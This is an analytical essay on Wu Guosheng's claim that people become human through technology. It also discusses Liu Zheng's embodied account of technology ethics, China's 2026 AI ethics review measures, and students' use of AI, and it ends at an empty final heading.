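# Wu Guosheng on technology ethics and the limits of governing AI

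## Wu Guosheng and the view that technology is more than a tool

Wu Guosheng (吴国盛, born 1964) is a historian and philosopher of science and technology at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Wu works partly in the philosophy of technology, the study of what technology is and how it bears on human life. Wu's main claim in this field is that people become human through technology. If that is right, nobody can settle what people are and what they want before asking which tools would serve them. Wu published a book of lectures on the subject in 2009 and applied the claim to artificial intelligence (AI) in autumn 2026, when a second edition came out.

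Wu earned a science degree at Peking University in 1983, a master's in philosophy there in 1986 and a doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in 1998, according to *Wu Guosheng*, a Tsinghua University staff profile. According to a note in Liu Zheng's *寓於身體* (roughly, "Dwelling in the Body"), a study of technology and ethics with a July 2025 preface by Wu, Wu was a researcher at the Academy's Institute of Philosophy from 1997 to 1999 and professor of philosophy at Peking University from 1999 to 2016, and is now at Tsinghua, where Wu also directs the science museum. Wu's books include *Greek Spatial Concepts* (1994), *Ideas of Time* (1996), *What is Science* (2016) and, most relevant here, *Lectures on the Philosophy of Technology* (技术哲学讲演录, 2009).

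The second edition of the *Lectures* adds three essays, whose titles translate as "Heidegger's Thinking on Technology", "Technology and Time" and "Philosophy of Technology in the AI Era". The Commercial Press launched it at its Hanfenlou bookshop in Beijing with a public conversation between Wu and Gu Qing, a director of the press. The journalist Shen Jiequn of *China Youth Daily* reported the conversation in *当AI开始替你思考，如何不沦为技术的“奴仆”* (Shen 沈, 2026), dated 6 November. The article lists the new essays without describing their arguments, and it mostly paraphrases Wu, quoting only a couple of short phrases. Wu gave a fuller statement thirteen years earlier in *Technology, Environment and Human Being* (Wu, 2013), an interview with a landscape architecture journal. Its subject is cities and wilderness, but Wu proofread the bilingual text, so its wording deserves more trust than a reporter's summary.

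### The instrumental view and Wu's objections

The instrumental view makes two claims about technology. The first is that technology is a neutral means. The same knife can cut bread or people, and nothing about the knife determines which. The second is that people choose their ends independently of technology. They wanted bread before they had knives, and would still want it without them. Someone could reject the first claim and keep the second, for instance by granting that guns make violence easier while insisting that the wish to hurt somebody comes from elsewhere.

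Gu opened the conversation by asking whether AI would replace people's ability to think, and whether technology would gradually slip out of human control. Both questions fit the instrumental picture quite well, because in both, people already have thought and control, and a separate device might take these away.

Wu began his reply, in Shen's paraphrase, by saying that technology has never really been at the centre of philosophical discussion. He said this was because technology is so much a part of daily life that people no longer notice it. When they do think about it, they think of material devices, and so they miss how widely technology is present in the body and in social life.

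Shen records no examples of this last point, but the 2013 interview contains some that fit. On the body, Wu said that moving a finger on a touchscreen comes close to being an act of will, so the change from keypads to touch involved more than styling. On social life, Wu described how Lewis Mumford, the American historian of cities and technology, compared the space shuttle to the pyramids. Each needs a huge number of people working together, and Mumford took the organisation of those people to be its real meaning. Wu also saw made spaces, such as the Greek public square and the Paris café, as closely connected to the politics and culture that produced them.

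None of this refutes the instrumental view yet. That technology goes unnoticed explains why people might hold a mistaken theory of it, but it does not show that the theory is mistaken. As for the body and social life, an instrumentalist can simply agree. Handwriting is a technique of the hand, a queue is a technique for sharing out something scarce, and both look like means to ends. A wider meaning for the word "technology" gives the instrumental view more ground to cover without showing that it fails on any of it. (The wider meaning does have a cost for Wu's own claim, which comes up below.)

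In the 2013 interview, Wu more directly attacked the view that technology is only a tool, saying that people used to regard technology as passive and neutral but now find that it has a certain autonomy and 能动性. The English version translates 能动性 as "dynamism", though "agency" or "active power" would be closer. This was hard to see before industrialization, but technology has since remade people and their surroundings so thoroughly that Wu called it a geological force. One consequence, according to Wu, is that designers and inventors cannot predict precisely what a new technology will lead to.

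"Autonomy" here probably means that a technology has effects beyond what anyone intended. It cannot mean that technology develops apart from people, because Wu rejected that idea in 2026 when explaining an attitude of "cautious optimism". But an instrumentalist can accept unpredictable effects. Medicines have side effects, and nobody concludes from this that a medicine is more than a means to health. To undermine the instrumental view, Wu needs a case in which a technology changes the ends it was meant to serve.

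### From clocks to human nature

Wu has one. In the same 2013 answer Wu offered punctuality as an example: the technical logic of clocks led people to form the idea of being on time. (The English text says only that the idea arose "along with the invention of clocks", which is weaker, since two things can arise together without one producing the other.)

Wu gives the clock example only one sentence, but it might be developed as follows. Two villagers without clocks can agree to meet at dawn or after the milking, and one can keep the other waiting, but neither can be four minutes late. Once both live by clocks, they can lose four minutes, apologise for them or hold them against someone else. Schools and railways start to run to the minute, and children learn to feel bad about being late. An adult who then buys a watch to be on time is using it for an end that earlier clocks helped to create.

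The constitutive claim is that people become what they are through technology, so no human nature exists apart from it.

1. People make technology.
2. Technology changes the people who live with it.
3. Some of what it changes is what they want and what they expect of one another.
4. People therefore become themselves through technology.
5. There is therefore no human nature beyond technology.

Wu asserts the first two steps and the last two. In Shen's paraphrase of the fourth, Wu says that people create technology and also accomplish themselves through it. The fifth is one of the few direct quotations in the report: "没有超越技术的人性", literally "there is no human nature that goes beyond technology". The third step is a reconstruction. Wu does not state it in either text, but the punctuality example is an instance of it. The argument needs this step because a technology that changed people's muscles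 or their air but not their purposes would still be only a means.

An instrumentalist will object at step three that perhaps clocks did not create a new end. People have always had reasons not to waste a neighbour's morning, and punctuality may just be that old consideration measured more finely. The objection is fair and hard to settle, but one point against it is that people often value punctuality where it serves nobody. Someone who lives alone and has no appointments can still feel that they got up late, so punctuality seems to be an end in its own right. The objection could still be right about many other technologies, since a better plough probably serves the same wish for food as a worse one.

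The move from step four to step five is harder to defend. Even if people become themselves through technology, it does not follow that technology supplies everything they become. A child becomes a speaker only through a particular language, such as Chinese or Finnish, but is born with the capacity to learn one, which a cat in the same household lacks. Human nature might likewise be a set of capacities that always need some technology to develop them but that no technology created.

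Wu could answer that such capacities are too thin to deserve the name "human nature". People who appeal to human nature usually mean something richer, like a natural way to raise children or a natural pace of work, and those do seem to depend on the tools and institutions around them. Shen's report hints at this answer later in the same paragraph, where it says that to understand people one cannot talk about human nature abstractly, apart from the technological environment. Somebody could follow that advice about method and still believe that people have inborn capacities, whereas the quoted phrase flatly denies that a certain thing exists. The report is so short that it is hard to tell whether Wu means the denial literally or as a strong way of putting the advice.

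There is also an old puzzle about who made the first tool, if people make technology but become people only through technology. The usual answer is that no fully formed human invented it. Creatures that were not quite human used things that were not quite tools, and each changed the other over a very long time. This seems coherent, but it means that steps one and four describe a single long process, and the numbered order above is only an order of explanation.

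### Where the claim comes from

Wu's interest in Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher whose 1953 lecture on technology is a standard starting point in the field, is well documented. One of the new essays is about Heidegger, and Tsinghua University lists phenomenological philosophy of science and technology among Wu's research interests. Phenomenology is the tradition of describing how things show up in lived experience, and Heidegger is one of its central figures. The Harvard-Yenching Institute's *Wu Guosheng*, a page on Wu's stay as a visiting scholar in 2004 and 2005, also mentions the phenomenology of science and technology, so the interest is not recent. Exactly what Wu takes from Heidegger is less certain and has to be inferred by comparing the two.

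Heidegger rejected the instrumental view too, and thought it did harm. An essay in Epoché Magazine explains his reasoning that people who see everything as a means to an end want mastery over everything, and so treat one another as means as well. He thought of technology instead as a "mode of revealing", a way in which things show up for people at all. Modern technology worried him in particular. Its essence, as the philosopher of technology Yuk Hui summarises the point in an introduction published by Urbanomic, is "enframing" (*Gestell*) rather than anything technological. Enframing is a changed relation between people and the world in which every being counts as stock that someone can measure, calculate and exploit. On this account, a river with a power station on it shows up as a supply of energy before anyone has decided what to do with the energy.

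Wu and Heidegger both deny that technology sits between a finished person and a finished world. *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (Thomson, 2025) presents Heidegger's question as how technology is transforming people and their worlds, and what they can and should do about it. In Shen's report, Wu makes a very similar point, that people should think about how their mode of being (存在方式) will change, and not merely about how technology will develop. Wu's 2013 remark that the space people live in comes before the space of mathematics also sounds phenomenological.

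But Wu's constitutive claim may conflict with the later Heidegger, at least as Plunkett (2024) reads him in *Technology, Dwelling, and Nature as "Resource"*. On this reading, modern technology keeps people from encountering their own essence, and another way of living, "dwelling", would let them encounter it. If Wu means literally that no human nature goes beyond technology, it is not obvious what essence modern technology could hide. Wu might reply that dwelling has its own technology, in building and craft, so the essence Heidegger had in mind lies beyond modern technology but not beyond technology altogether. The two views would then be compatible.

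According to Shen, Wu concluded that everyone should be technology's master and not its servant. This creates another tension, because Heidegger, on *Epoché*'s account, traced similar language about mastery to the instrumental view. Wu may just have been speaking loosely because he was at a book launch.

The wording of Wu's 2026 position most closely matches his 2013 account of Mumford. Wu explained that for Mumford technology is not a passive tool but a necessary medium through which people express and accomplish themselves, and he summarized this as "人类通过技术变成人" (people become human through technology). The verb for "accomplish" (成就) also appears in Shen's 2026 paraphrase. The English version of the interview loses the idea almost completely. There, people become human because "we can take advantage of technology", a claim that an instrumentalist could also accept.

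Wu was describing Mumford's view there, with evident approval, but this is easy to miss. The journal printed one sentence from the passage in large type, that technology is not an external tool at all but an expression of humanity's inner self-domestication, and left out the words attributing it to Mumford. As Wu retells it, the evidence is that people used metal for necklaces and rings before knives and ploughs, and cultivated flowers before wheat or barley, which Wu called astonishing. Even if Mumford was right about the order, it shows that early technology was not always *useful*, not that it made people human. Mumford also held, in Wu's account, that the mind is the key to people's being human. If technology expresses a mind, then something human seems to be there already for it to express. Mumford's view therefore supports the constitutive claim less well than the matching verb suggests.

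Another possible source is Bernard Stiegler, the French philosopher who argued that human beings have no fixed nature of their own and make up for this with tools, which also carry memory from one generation to the next. This is closer to Wu's quoted phrase than anything in Mumford. The Chinese translation of Stiegler's main work, *Technics and Time*, has the same title as Wu's new essay, 技术与时间. The shared title suggests a link, but Wu does not name Stiegler in the interview or in Shen's report, and having written a book on ideas of time in 1996, he had reason enough to write about technology and time without Stiegler. The idea is also now widespread in European philosophy. In *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*, Pavanini (2024) calls it "constitutive technicity" and, like Wu, applies it to AI.

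### A weak reading and a strong one

How much does the constitutive claim actually rule out? That depends on which of two things it means.

On a weak reading, the claim is that every known human life has involved technology. This is almost certainly true, especially given how broadly Wu uses the word. If technology includes trained movements of the body and ways of organising people, a life without it would have no learned skills or social arrangements, and nobody would expect to find one. But the weak reading is compatible with the instrumental view, since every known human life has also involved food, and food can still be a means to staying alive.

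On a strong reading, the claim is that every standard people use to judge technology, whether efficiency or a natural way of life, is itself partly a product of technology. This reading contradicts the instrumental view because it denies that people choose their ends independently of technology.

Wu never states the strong reading outright, but a fair amount of the 2013 interview leans towards it. Untouched nature is the most obvious candidate for a standard outside technology, and Wu argued that even the wilderness of American nature reserves is designed, laid out to an artist's eye for people who need a rest from industrial life. Wu also said that protecting nature and conquering it are the same kind of activity, since in both cases people are looking after their own way of living. When judging technologies, Wu always compared one technical way of life with another. Wu thought cheap, uniform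 Bauhaus housing was defensible when most people had nowhere decent to live, and that insisting on distinctive architecture then might have been the greater evil. In today's Chinese cities, Wu thought, the same logic does damage because it is the only one on offer. On this view, a way of life should be judged by whether it suits the people living it, here and now, and Wu ranked being suitable above being correct.

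Other remarks suggest the opposite. Wu traced the touchscreen partly to a root in human nature (人性的根源), as if human nature were something designers could consult. Wu also reported with approval Mumford's complaint that large technical systems crush the individual and stifle self-awareness. Mumford's standard here is the freedom of the mind, and neither Wu nor Mumford (as Wu presents him) suggests that technology produces this freedom. On balance, Wu's texts support a stronger claim than the weak reading, namely that technology shapes many of the standards people judge it by. They do not establish that it shapes all of them, and it is not clear that Wu has tried to show this.

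The instrumentalist's best reply is that people shaped by tools can still choose among them. Someone brought up with clocks can go without a watch for a week and decide whether life is better. Where a standard came from does not settle whether it is a good one. People who learn to reason in a particular language can still notice that a sentence in it is false, or that it lacks a word they need. So the instrumentalist can accept that clocks taught people to value punctuality and still hold that people can now examine that value and keep it or drop it.

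This reply seems right, and nothing in Wu's texts denies that people can choose, but it gives up part of the instrumental view, which said that people choose their ends independently of technology. The person taking off the watch is weighing punctuality against, say, a sense of unhurried time, which probably means most to somebody who has lived by the clock. The choice is genuine, but technology has helped shape both ends. To restore full independence, the instrumentalist would need some ends that no technology helped shape. Relief from pain and not starving are plausible examples, since an infant wants both before it has learned to use anything. If ends like these are enough to judge a technology by, then the strong reading holds for punctuality but not for relief from pain.

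## Can ethical rules keep pace with technology?

Wu's main remarks on ethics are in the preface to Liu's book on the body, technology and ethics, which Wu signed on 28 July 2025. Traditional technology ethics, Wu says there, connects technology with ethics only through technology's consequences, and has not uncovered the deeper, internal link between them. (Technology ethics is the study of how people ought to make and use technology, together with the rules they draw from it.)

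If the link between ethics and technology is external, people judge technology from outside, usually by its consequences. If the link is internal, the two share a source, so norms are already present in technical activity. For example, an inspector who tests whether a chair will hold an adult's weight is applying an external norm, while a joiner who won't sell a wobbly chair, whether or not anyone will inspect it, probably has an internal one.

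The complaint that ethics is too slow comes from Liu's introduction, not Wu's preface. Wu praises the book warmly but may not agree with all of its arguments. Web searches found no statement of Wu's own view on the pace of ethics, including on gene editing and AI. The closest is a remark in Shen's 2026 report that the development of technology needs continuing adjustment by society, which someone could accept whether they thought ethics was hopelessly behind or only slightly behind.

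### Why rules tend to come late

Wu's point about consequences helps to explain Liu's complaint about lateness. A rule based on consequences can be written only after somebody has suffered the effect or foreseen it. Effects are hardest to foresee when a technology is new. By the time they are plain, people have built businesses and habits around the technology and don't want to give it up. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described this problem in 1980.

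Liu describes the result with two Chinese sayings, comparing ethics to "Zhuge Liang after the event", a master strategist whose advice arrives once the battle is over, and to mending the pen after the sheep have gone. Liu writes that engineers see ethics as a barrier across the fast lane, which may not stop them but slows them down often enough to annoy them. Ethicists think the engineers are irresponsible for ignoring what their work does to society.

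Some of Liu's examples support this picture better than others. One is He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018. Liu calls this a serious breach of the basic limits of bioethics, so the limits already existed when He Jiankui crossed them. Another is fraud with deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio), which Liu notes is illegal. Liang Zheng, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, says in Wang Meihua's newspaper interview *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？* (2026) that harming people or their property is illegal whether or not the culprit uses AI. The problem in these cases was enforcement. Liu's better examples are self-driving cars that kill people and software that dismisses workers it rates as inefficient, because it was unclear how responsibility divides between people and machines in those cases.

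Wu's word "only" also seems too strong. Doctors have to ask for consent before they try a new treatment on someone, regardless of what the treatment turns out to do. This rule is based on a person's right to consent rather than a prediction of the treatment's effects, so it is in place before the treatment exists.

Liu traces the lateness to a split in modern thought that long predates AI. Aristotle held that every craft aims at some good, and in the ancient world, on Liu's account, a craftsman's good work was closely tied to good character and standing. Modern thought then separated what is from what ought to be, and persons from things. Persons have free will and moral aims, while things are means that persons use, which is close to the instrumental view. Technology belongs with things and ethics with persons, so law, procedure and public opinion have to tie the two together by force. Liu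 thinks these ties are now failing because technologies such as AI have begun to take part in people's moral choices and sometimes to decide them.

Liu takes the lateness of ethics as evidence that its link to technology is external. But a norm's timing doesn't show where it came from. The consent rule is external and came early, so ethics can be timely without an internal link. Norms can also develop within a technical practice and still come late. The first people to work with X-rays learned to shield themselves after many had burned their hands, so an internal link wouldn't guarantee that ethics keeps pace.

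### Liu's alternative, and three rivals

Liu looks for the internal link between technology and ethics in the work of Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French phenomenologist who put the perceiving body at the centre of philosophy. As Wu summarises the argument, technology begins in the body's basic skilfulness and ethics begins in the norms of bodily perception, so they have one origin. In one of Merleau-Ponty's examples, a person looking at a painting in a gallery steps back until it looks right. Stepping back takes skill, and "right" is a norm, but the person has not consulted a rule. Liu describes such norms as an ability to respond to the "invitation" of things and of other people before any reflection.

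Liu also needs the idea of reversibility. When someone's right hand touches their left, the roles can switch so that the left hand touches the right. Wu says that Liu uses this to explain both how technology and ethics work within the body and how they diverge, but Wu does not explain how the argument works. Presumably the idea is that a being who needs a body to act on others can also be hurt because they have one, and that this matters for ethics.

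It is much harder to explain why reading a stranger's messages is wrong than why there is a right distance for viewing a painting. Liu's first chapter includes a short section on the step from bodily norms to social and cultural ones, and much depends on that step. It is harder to make when the people affected are far away. An engineer training a system to sort job applications never meets the applicants it will reject, so nothing the engineer perceives "invites" a response to them.

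With this account in hand, Liu assesses three existing attempts to join technology and ethics. (The criticisms below are as Wu reports them, and the everyday examples are only illustrations.)

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek proposes that designers build moral guidance into things, such as a car that chimes until the driver fastens the seat belt. Liu objects that steering people through artefacts will eventually fail if designers do not understand the body's own perceptual norms. Some drivers do buckle the belt behind their backs and sit on it. But the objection applies only if designers lack that understanding, and Liu's book goes on to sketch a design approach that takes the body into account, so Liu seems to be amending Verbeek's proposal rather than refuting it. Design also may not need the amendment to work. Speed bumps, for example, slow cars quite reliably. Liu could reply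 that they slow drivers without making them careful, in which case the disagreement is about whether ethics should aim for safe streets or careful drivers.

In the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's model of skill acquisition, beginners follow rules, and with long practice they come to see directly what a situation calls for. Dreyfus thought that people might become ethically mature in much the same way. Drawing on Michel Foucault, the French historian of discipline, Liu objects that learning a skill is also a process in which the body disciplines itself, and that a model without this cannot really unite technology and ethics. Dreyfus's model does have a gap, since a pickpocket becomes an expert by the same stages as a nurse. But pickpockets also practise hard, so it is less clear that discipline fills the gap.

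The last approach is biomedical moral enhancement, which means making people behave better by acting directly on their brains. Xu Xiangdong (2025), in *Neuroessentialism and the Dilemma of Moral Bioenhancement*, explains that some theorists first proposed it in reply to conservative critics of human enhancement, and that it later became a proposal in its own right. Xu argues that intervening in the brain cannot by itself improve morality, given what morality is. Liu's objection, which would apply even if it could, is that enhancement takes away the process of acquiring virtue and the richness of bodily experience that goes with it, and leaves people with monotonous patterns of reaction.

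This is the most persuasive of the three criticisms, at least against a treatment that produced good behaviour directly. It is weaker against a treatment that only made learning possible. For example, someone who flies into rages might need a drug to stay calm long enough to practise patience, but they would still be doing the practising themselves.

Liu ends with embodied AI, which gives an artificial system a body, such as a robot, through which it can sense and act. Liu argues that building mechanical bodies will not produce general intelligence in the true sense, because mechanical hardware cannot reproduce the reversibility of the lived body. An engineer might answer that a robot with touch sensors in both hands can register touching and being touched. Liu would probably call that two streams of data, not one body feeling itself. But that would make the argument about experience, and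 it would not show that a robot must fail at any particular task. Wu remarks that the book's discussion of AI is rather brief (about eight pages) and that the topic leaves plenty of room for further work.

Liu's argument also complicates the search for an internal link. If norms begin in a living body and AI has no such body, an AI system has no norms of its own in Liu's sense. Norms would have to come from the people who build and use it, or from rules imposed from outside. On Liu's premises, external rules seem more necessary for AI than for carpentry.

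### China's ethics review of AI

China now has rules of this kind. *Grasping the New Characteristics of New Sci-Tech Revolution and Its Ethical Issues*, by Li Zhengfeng and Liu Yaoyao (2024), gives one reason for such rules: ethical problems that used to appear when people applied a technology now appear during research, for instance over the data developers collect to train a model. A check at the point of sale would miss these problems.

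The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and ten other bodies published a draft on 7 August 2025. An English version is CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University. The draft covered AI work that might pose ethical risks, and made universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies responsible for managing the ethics of their own projects. Those with the means had to set up an ethics committee, fund it and let it work independently. The head of a project had to apply to the committee, or to an outside service centre, with a plan and an assessment of the risks. The reviewers normally had 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. They were to examine five matters:

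1. Fairness, including whether the data and algorithms lead to bias or exploit people.
2. Controllability and trustworthiness, including whether the system holds up in extreme conditions and whether users can intervene.
3. Transparency and explainability, including whether developers disclose the system's purpose and risks.
4. Accountability, including whether logs let someone trace a fault to a particular stage and a responsible person.
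5. The competence of the staff, the value of the work, and whether its benefits justify its risks.

The final measures, still issued on a trial basis, are dated 20 March 2026 and took effect that day, according to the Chinese text that the Institute of Physics in Beijing (2026) reprinted in its newsletter. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported the ministry's announcement two weeks later. The drafters removed the wording about having the means, and the duty to set up a committee now follows the general rules on science ethics. The five matters became six. Human well-being now comes first, privacy has its own heading, and staff qualifications have moved under accountability. In May the ministry started a pilot programme in selected provincial-level regions to work out how review should run in practice, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program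 for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

After approving a project, committees must review it again, generally within 12 months, and may suspend or end it if the risks have changed. Three kinds of work also need a second review by outside experts, with follow-up generally within six months. The trade newspaper 中国电子报 lists them as human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health, systems that can mobilise or guide public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety is at risk. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), a commentary with an unofficial translation, interprets the measures as requiring approval before a project starts, and compares the continuing checks to the regulation of medicines.

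If committees do the job properly, somebody has to consider each project's possible harms before anyone suffers them, which answers much of the charge that ethical rules come too late. The answer is weaker for new kinds of harm, because the review headings cover problems such as bias, opacity and loss of privacy, which people learned to worry about from earlier systems. Xinhua's report on the pilot names emotional dependence on AI as an increasingly prominent risk, yet it is not among the six review headings. A committee could consider it under human well-being, or the second expert review might catch it, but only if somebody thought of it.

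Under the draft, applicants were to assess the risks of a system's intended use, misuse and abuse. The corresponding clause in the final text mentions only the risks of its expected applications, though it adds measures for monitoring and early warning. The clause ends with "etc.", so a strict committee could still ask about misuse. But many surprises come from misuse, and the drafters now rely less on anticipating problems and more on detecting them.

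Zhu Yue (2025), a legal scholar at Tongji University, wrote in a Shanghai newspaper that the draft embeds ethics both in organisations and in every stage of an AI system's life. Liu would probably still call the link between ethics and technology external. In the introduction, Liu says that one mark of an external link is that technology is reviewed under outside norms, and a committee with a list of headings fits that description whether it meets before or after the work.

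Some of the headings, though, are closer to engineers' own norms than others. The rule on traceability extends a norm that programmers already follow, since they keep logs to find faults and many would think badly of a colleague who didn't. Fair access to jobs or loans is further from those norms. A system that ranks loan applicants can run quickly and without errors and still treat some of them unjustly, and a programmer can write it well without noticing. The measures therefore look mostly external to engineering, though a few build on norms that engineers already have.

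### Making rules in advance

Wang Qian and Zhang Wei (2026), philosophers at Dalian University of Technology, share part of Wu's complaint. In *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development*, they say that existing rules for AI mostly respond to harms that have already appeared, and they describe this as thinking in terms of consequences. Their claim is out of date about when review happens under China's measures, which had been in force for months when the article came out in August 2026. It more fairly describes where the headings came from.

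Wang and Zhang propose raising ethical questions earlier. Before developers pursue a technically possible direction, engineers and ethicists should ask together whether anyone ought to pursue it, and halt some directions at that point. Wang and Zhang think engineers, managers and officials may give too much weight to the benefits, while humanities scholars and the public may worry about ethics without identifying the real problem. For later stages, they propose governance that changes with the technology, and periodic reflection and readjustment.

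Wang and Zhang also suggest a warning sign. Suppose a new AI service brings its maker large profits, while users find it no safer or more convenient and have to keep handing over personal information and promising not to hold the company liable. They would treat that as suspicious even if nobody can yet point to an injury. This is a useful reply to the claim that rules must wait for effects, because a company's terms are visible on the first day. The sign is not very precise, since plenty of harmless services have one-sided terms.

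Wang and Zhang also propose building morality into products, for example with a timer that makes young people rest from a screen. This is Verbeek's approach, and Liu's criticism applies to it, because a teenager can wait out the timer without learning when to stop. Wang and Zhang describe AI as a tool, so someone can argue for early rules while keeping at least part of the instrumental view. The case for early rules therefore does not depend on Wu's diagnosis being right.

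Wu's view suggests a limit to foresight. If clocks helped to create the value of punctuality, then nobody before clocks could have written a good rule about it, and some of the standards by which people will judge AI may form only as they live with it. Rules would then need revising however early they were written. In Wang Meihua's interview, Liang accepts that governance often lags and recommends small, quick steps: checking whether existing law can deal with a problem when it appears, then issuing guidance, and leaving firmer regulation until people understand the matter better. For the gravest unknowns, such as editing the genes of future children, Liang would draw red lines beforehand. Drawing such a line requires only admitting that nobody knows what would happen. *Research on Adaptive Mechanisms of Ethical Review of Science and Technology* (Ma Jie, 2026) applies a similar idea to the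 reviewers, who would keep adjusting their judgments about cases, their principles and their background theories to one another.

A rule written early can still take effect late. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and planned for its duties on high-risk systems to apply later. A 2026 amendment postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. That ban took effect in December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). People had already been using such apps on others for years, so the EU acted sooner on a harm it had seen than on many of those it had tried to anticipate.

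## Responsibility and governance when technology shapes the people who govern

If Wu is right that people become what they are through technology, then the people who write the rules for AI, including members of ethics committees, owe some of their aims and abilities to the kind of thing they are judging. They cannot judge it from a position that technology has not influenced. An official who grew up with instant search results may regard a week's delay as a fault in itself. A reviewer who has always relied on AI summaries of applications may never have learned to find problems buried in the full text.

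### What follows from this, and what doesn't

Governance therefore has to change when people change, even if the technology stays the same. Suppose a hospital requires a doctor to check every diagnosis an AI system makes. The rule assumes that doctors can diagnose without the system. The first doctors to work under it can, because they trained before the system arrived. Twenty years later, most of their successors may have trained with the system from the start, and their checks may be much less reliable. Anyone reviewing the rule would have to test the doctors as well as the system.

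Even if nobody has a standpoint free of technology, governance need not be futile, because people's standpoints still differ. A teacher who learned to write essays before chatbots existed will notice different things from a pupil who has always had one, and each can correct the other. Ma Jie's reviewers also need no fixed point outside their judgments, principles and background theories, which they adjust to fit one another. Moral philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium. But if AI shifted all three in the same direction, they would still fit together, and the reviewers would have no reason to suspect a problem. Disagreement between people with different histories gives some protection, but people will disagree less if everyone uses the same few systems.

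Someone can still be responsible when technology shapes the people who govern it. The philosopher Liu Dachun argues in *Ethical Reflection on Modern Technology* that people who treat technology as a tool and people who treat it as an enslaver are both evading human responsibility. Presumably an engineer who calls a system a mere tool can blame its users, while one who thinks technology rules people can say nobody could have stopped it. Someone who learned to drive among bad drivers is still to blame for running a red light if they could have stopped. If they could not, the blame often falls on an earlier choice, such as the choice to drive drunk. In the hospital, a young doctor who misses the system's mistake may deserve less blame than the people who designed the training.

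### Cautious optimism

Shen reports that when Gu asked about control, Wu said the new wave of panic about AI makes the philosophy of technology more urgent, and called his own attitude "cautious optimism" (谨慎的乐观主义). In Wu's view, people make AI, and their activity and social conditions always influence how it develops, so technology is not a separate side that goes its own way.

This is a good reply to fatalism, and there is evidence for it. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, gives an example in a July 2026 speech, published in English as Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026). A few years ago, officials at the California Public Utilities Commission told Xue's group that self-driving technology was ready for the road and particularly well suited to long-haul trucking. But they did not expect trucking companies to adopt it quickly, because the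 truck drivers' unions strongly opposed it.

But the example doesn't justify optimism. Xue adds that tired drivers are common in long-haul transport and that self-driving trucks could greatly reduce accidents, so the unions may have protected jobs while preventing a change that would have saved lives. Wu's premise would also hold if companies raced to release systems that none of them understood, since racing is a human activity and competition is a social condition. To justify optimism, Wu would have to show that people are likely to use their influence well. Shen records no argument for this, and Wu may have used the word "cautious" to acknowledge the gap.

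Wu says that the development of technology needs continuing adjustment by society (社会层面的持续调适). The word "continuing" fits the hospital case, where a rule that was sound at first became unsound as the doctors changed. But Wu does not say who should adjust what, and names no law, institution or technical safeguard in Shen's report or the 2025 preface. Such proposals would most naturally appear in the new essay on the philosophy of technology in the AI era.

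It is also unclear which way the adjustment should go. In a *People's Daily* overseas edition interview, *当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？* (2026), Zhu Konglin, a professor of AI at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, asks whether technology serves people or people adapt to technology. A school can adjust by redesigning its exams so that pupils can't use chatbots in them, or by giving up on essays.

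### Students and the abilities worth keeping

Wu works through only one example, students' use of AI. Gu worried that young people who rely on AI too early might lose the chance to build knowledge and ability through study and repeated practice. Wu replied that AI can quickly retrieve and combine what humanity has learned, and he approved of students using it to explain a hard problem, broaden their knowledge or prompt their own thinking. But he said that students who let AI think for them may miss training they need, and that having it do their homework or exams damages the purpose of learning.

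This implies a test, which is whether a use of AI preserves the training through which people gain their abilities. The test sorts uses, not products. The same chatbot can pass at seven o'clock, when a student asks why a proof works, and fail at eight, when the student asks it to write the next one. Two essays can be equally good though only one of them taught its writer anything. Liu Zheng's objection to moral enhancement, that it takes away the process of acquiring virtue, has the same form, and Liu Zheng presents it as a move from consequences to process. (Lost training is itself a consequence, though, so someone who judges technology by its effects could adopt Wu's test by counting the effects on the user.)

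The criterion applies less well to exams than to homework. A student who revises honestly for months and then cheats with AI in the exam has lost very little training. The cheating mainly prevents the teacher from knowing what the student can do. This matters for governance too, because hospitals and regulators rely on qualifications when they choose people to check AI systems.

Explanations are also hard to classify. In a July 2026 commentary on students who hand their thinking over to AI, the journalist Wang Meihua praises the slow work of "gnawing" (啃) at a difficult book until it makes sense. Wang compares going straight to the conclusion to eating bread that somebody else has chewed. Wu approves of explanations, but a student who asks for one after two minutes skips the gnawing. Whether the explanation helps probably depends on how long the student has already been stuck, which is hard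 to write into a school rule.

Deciding which abilities to preserve is harder still. Wang accepts that the abacus, the calculator and the search engine each freed people from mental labour, and counts this as progress. Few people regret that schools stopped teaching square roots by hand. Wang thinks generative AI is different because it is meant to replace creation and critical thought, the core of human intelligence in Wang's view. But people have not always seen these as the core. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who complains that writing will make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. The king was probably right about memory, but most readers still think writing was worth the loss. Someone who believed in a fixed human nature could ask which abilities belong to it, but Wu, who says that no human nature goes beyond technology, can't easily do that.

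Wu could instead give priority to the abilities people need to judge technology. He does not say this, but it would fit his position. Someone who has forgotten how to take square roots can notice the loss and learn again, but a person who can no longer follow an argument may be unable to tell whether giving up arguments was a mistake. The same reasoning would support preserving the ability to diagnose unaided, at least in enough doctors to check the system.

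Users can't apply the test on their own, because the person who uses the AI is not always the one who loses the training. A senior lawyer who drafts a contract with AI already knows how to draft, but the junior who would otherwise have written it misses the practice. If every senior lawyer does this, the profession will eventually have nobody who can check a contract. Wang Qian and Zhang Wei similarly worry that simpler ways of passing on culture will weaken its stable development. A law firm could reserve some drafting for juniors, but it would be slower than its competitors unless they did the same.

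### Masters and servants

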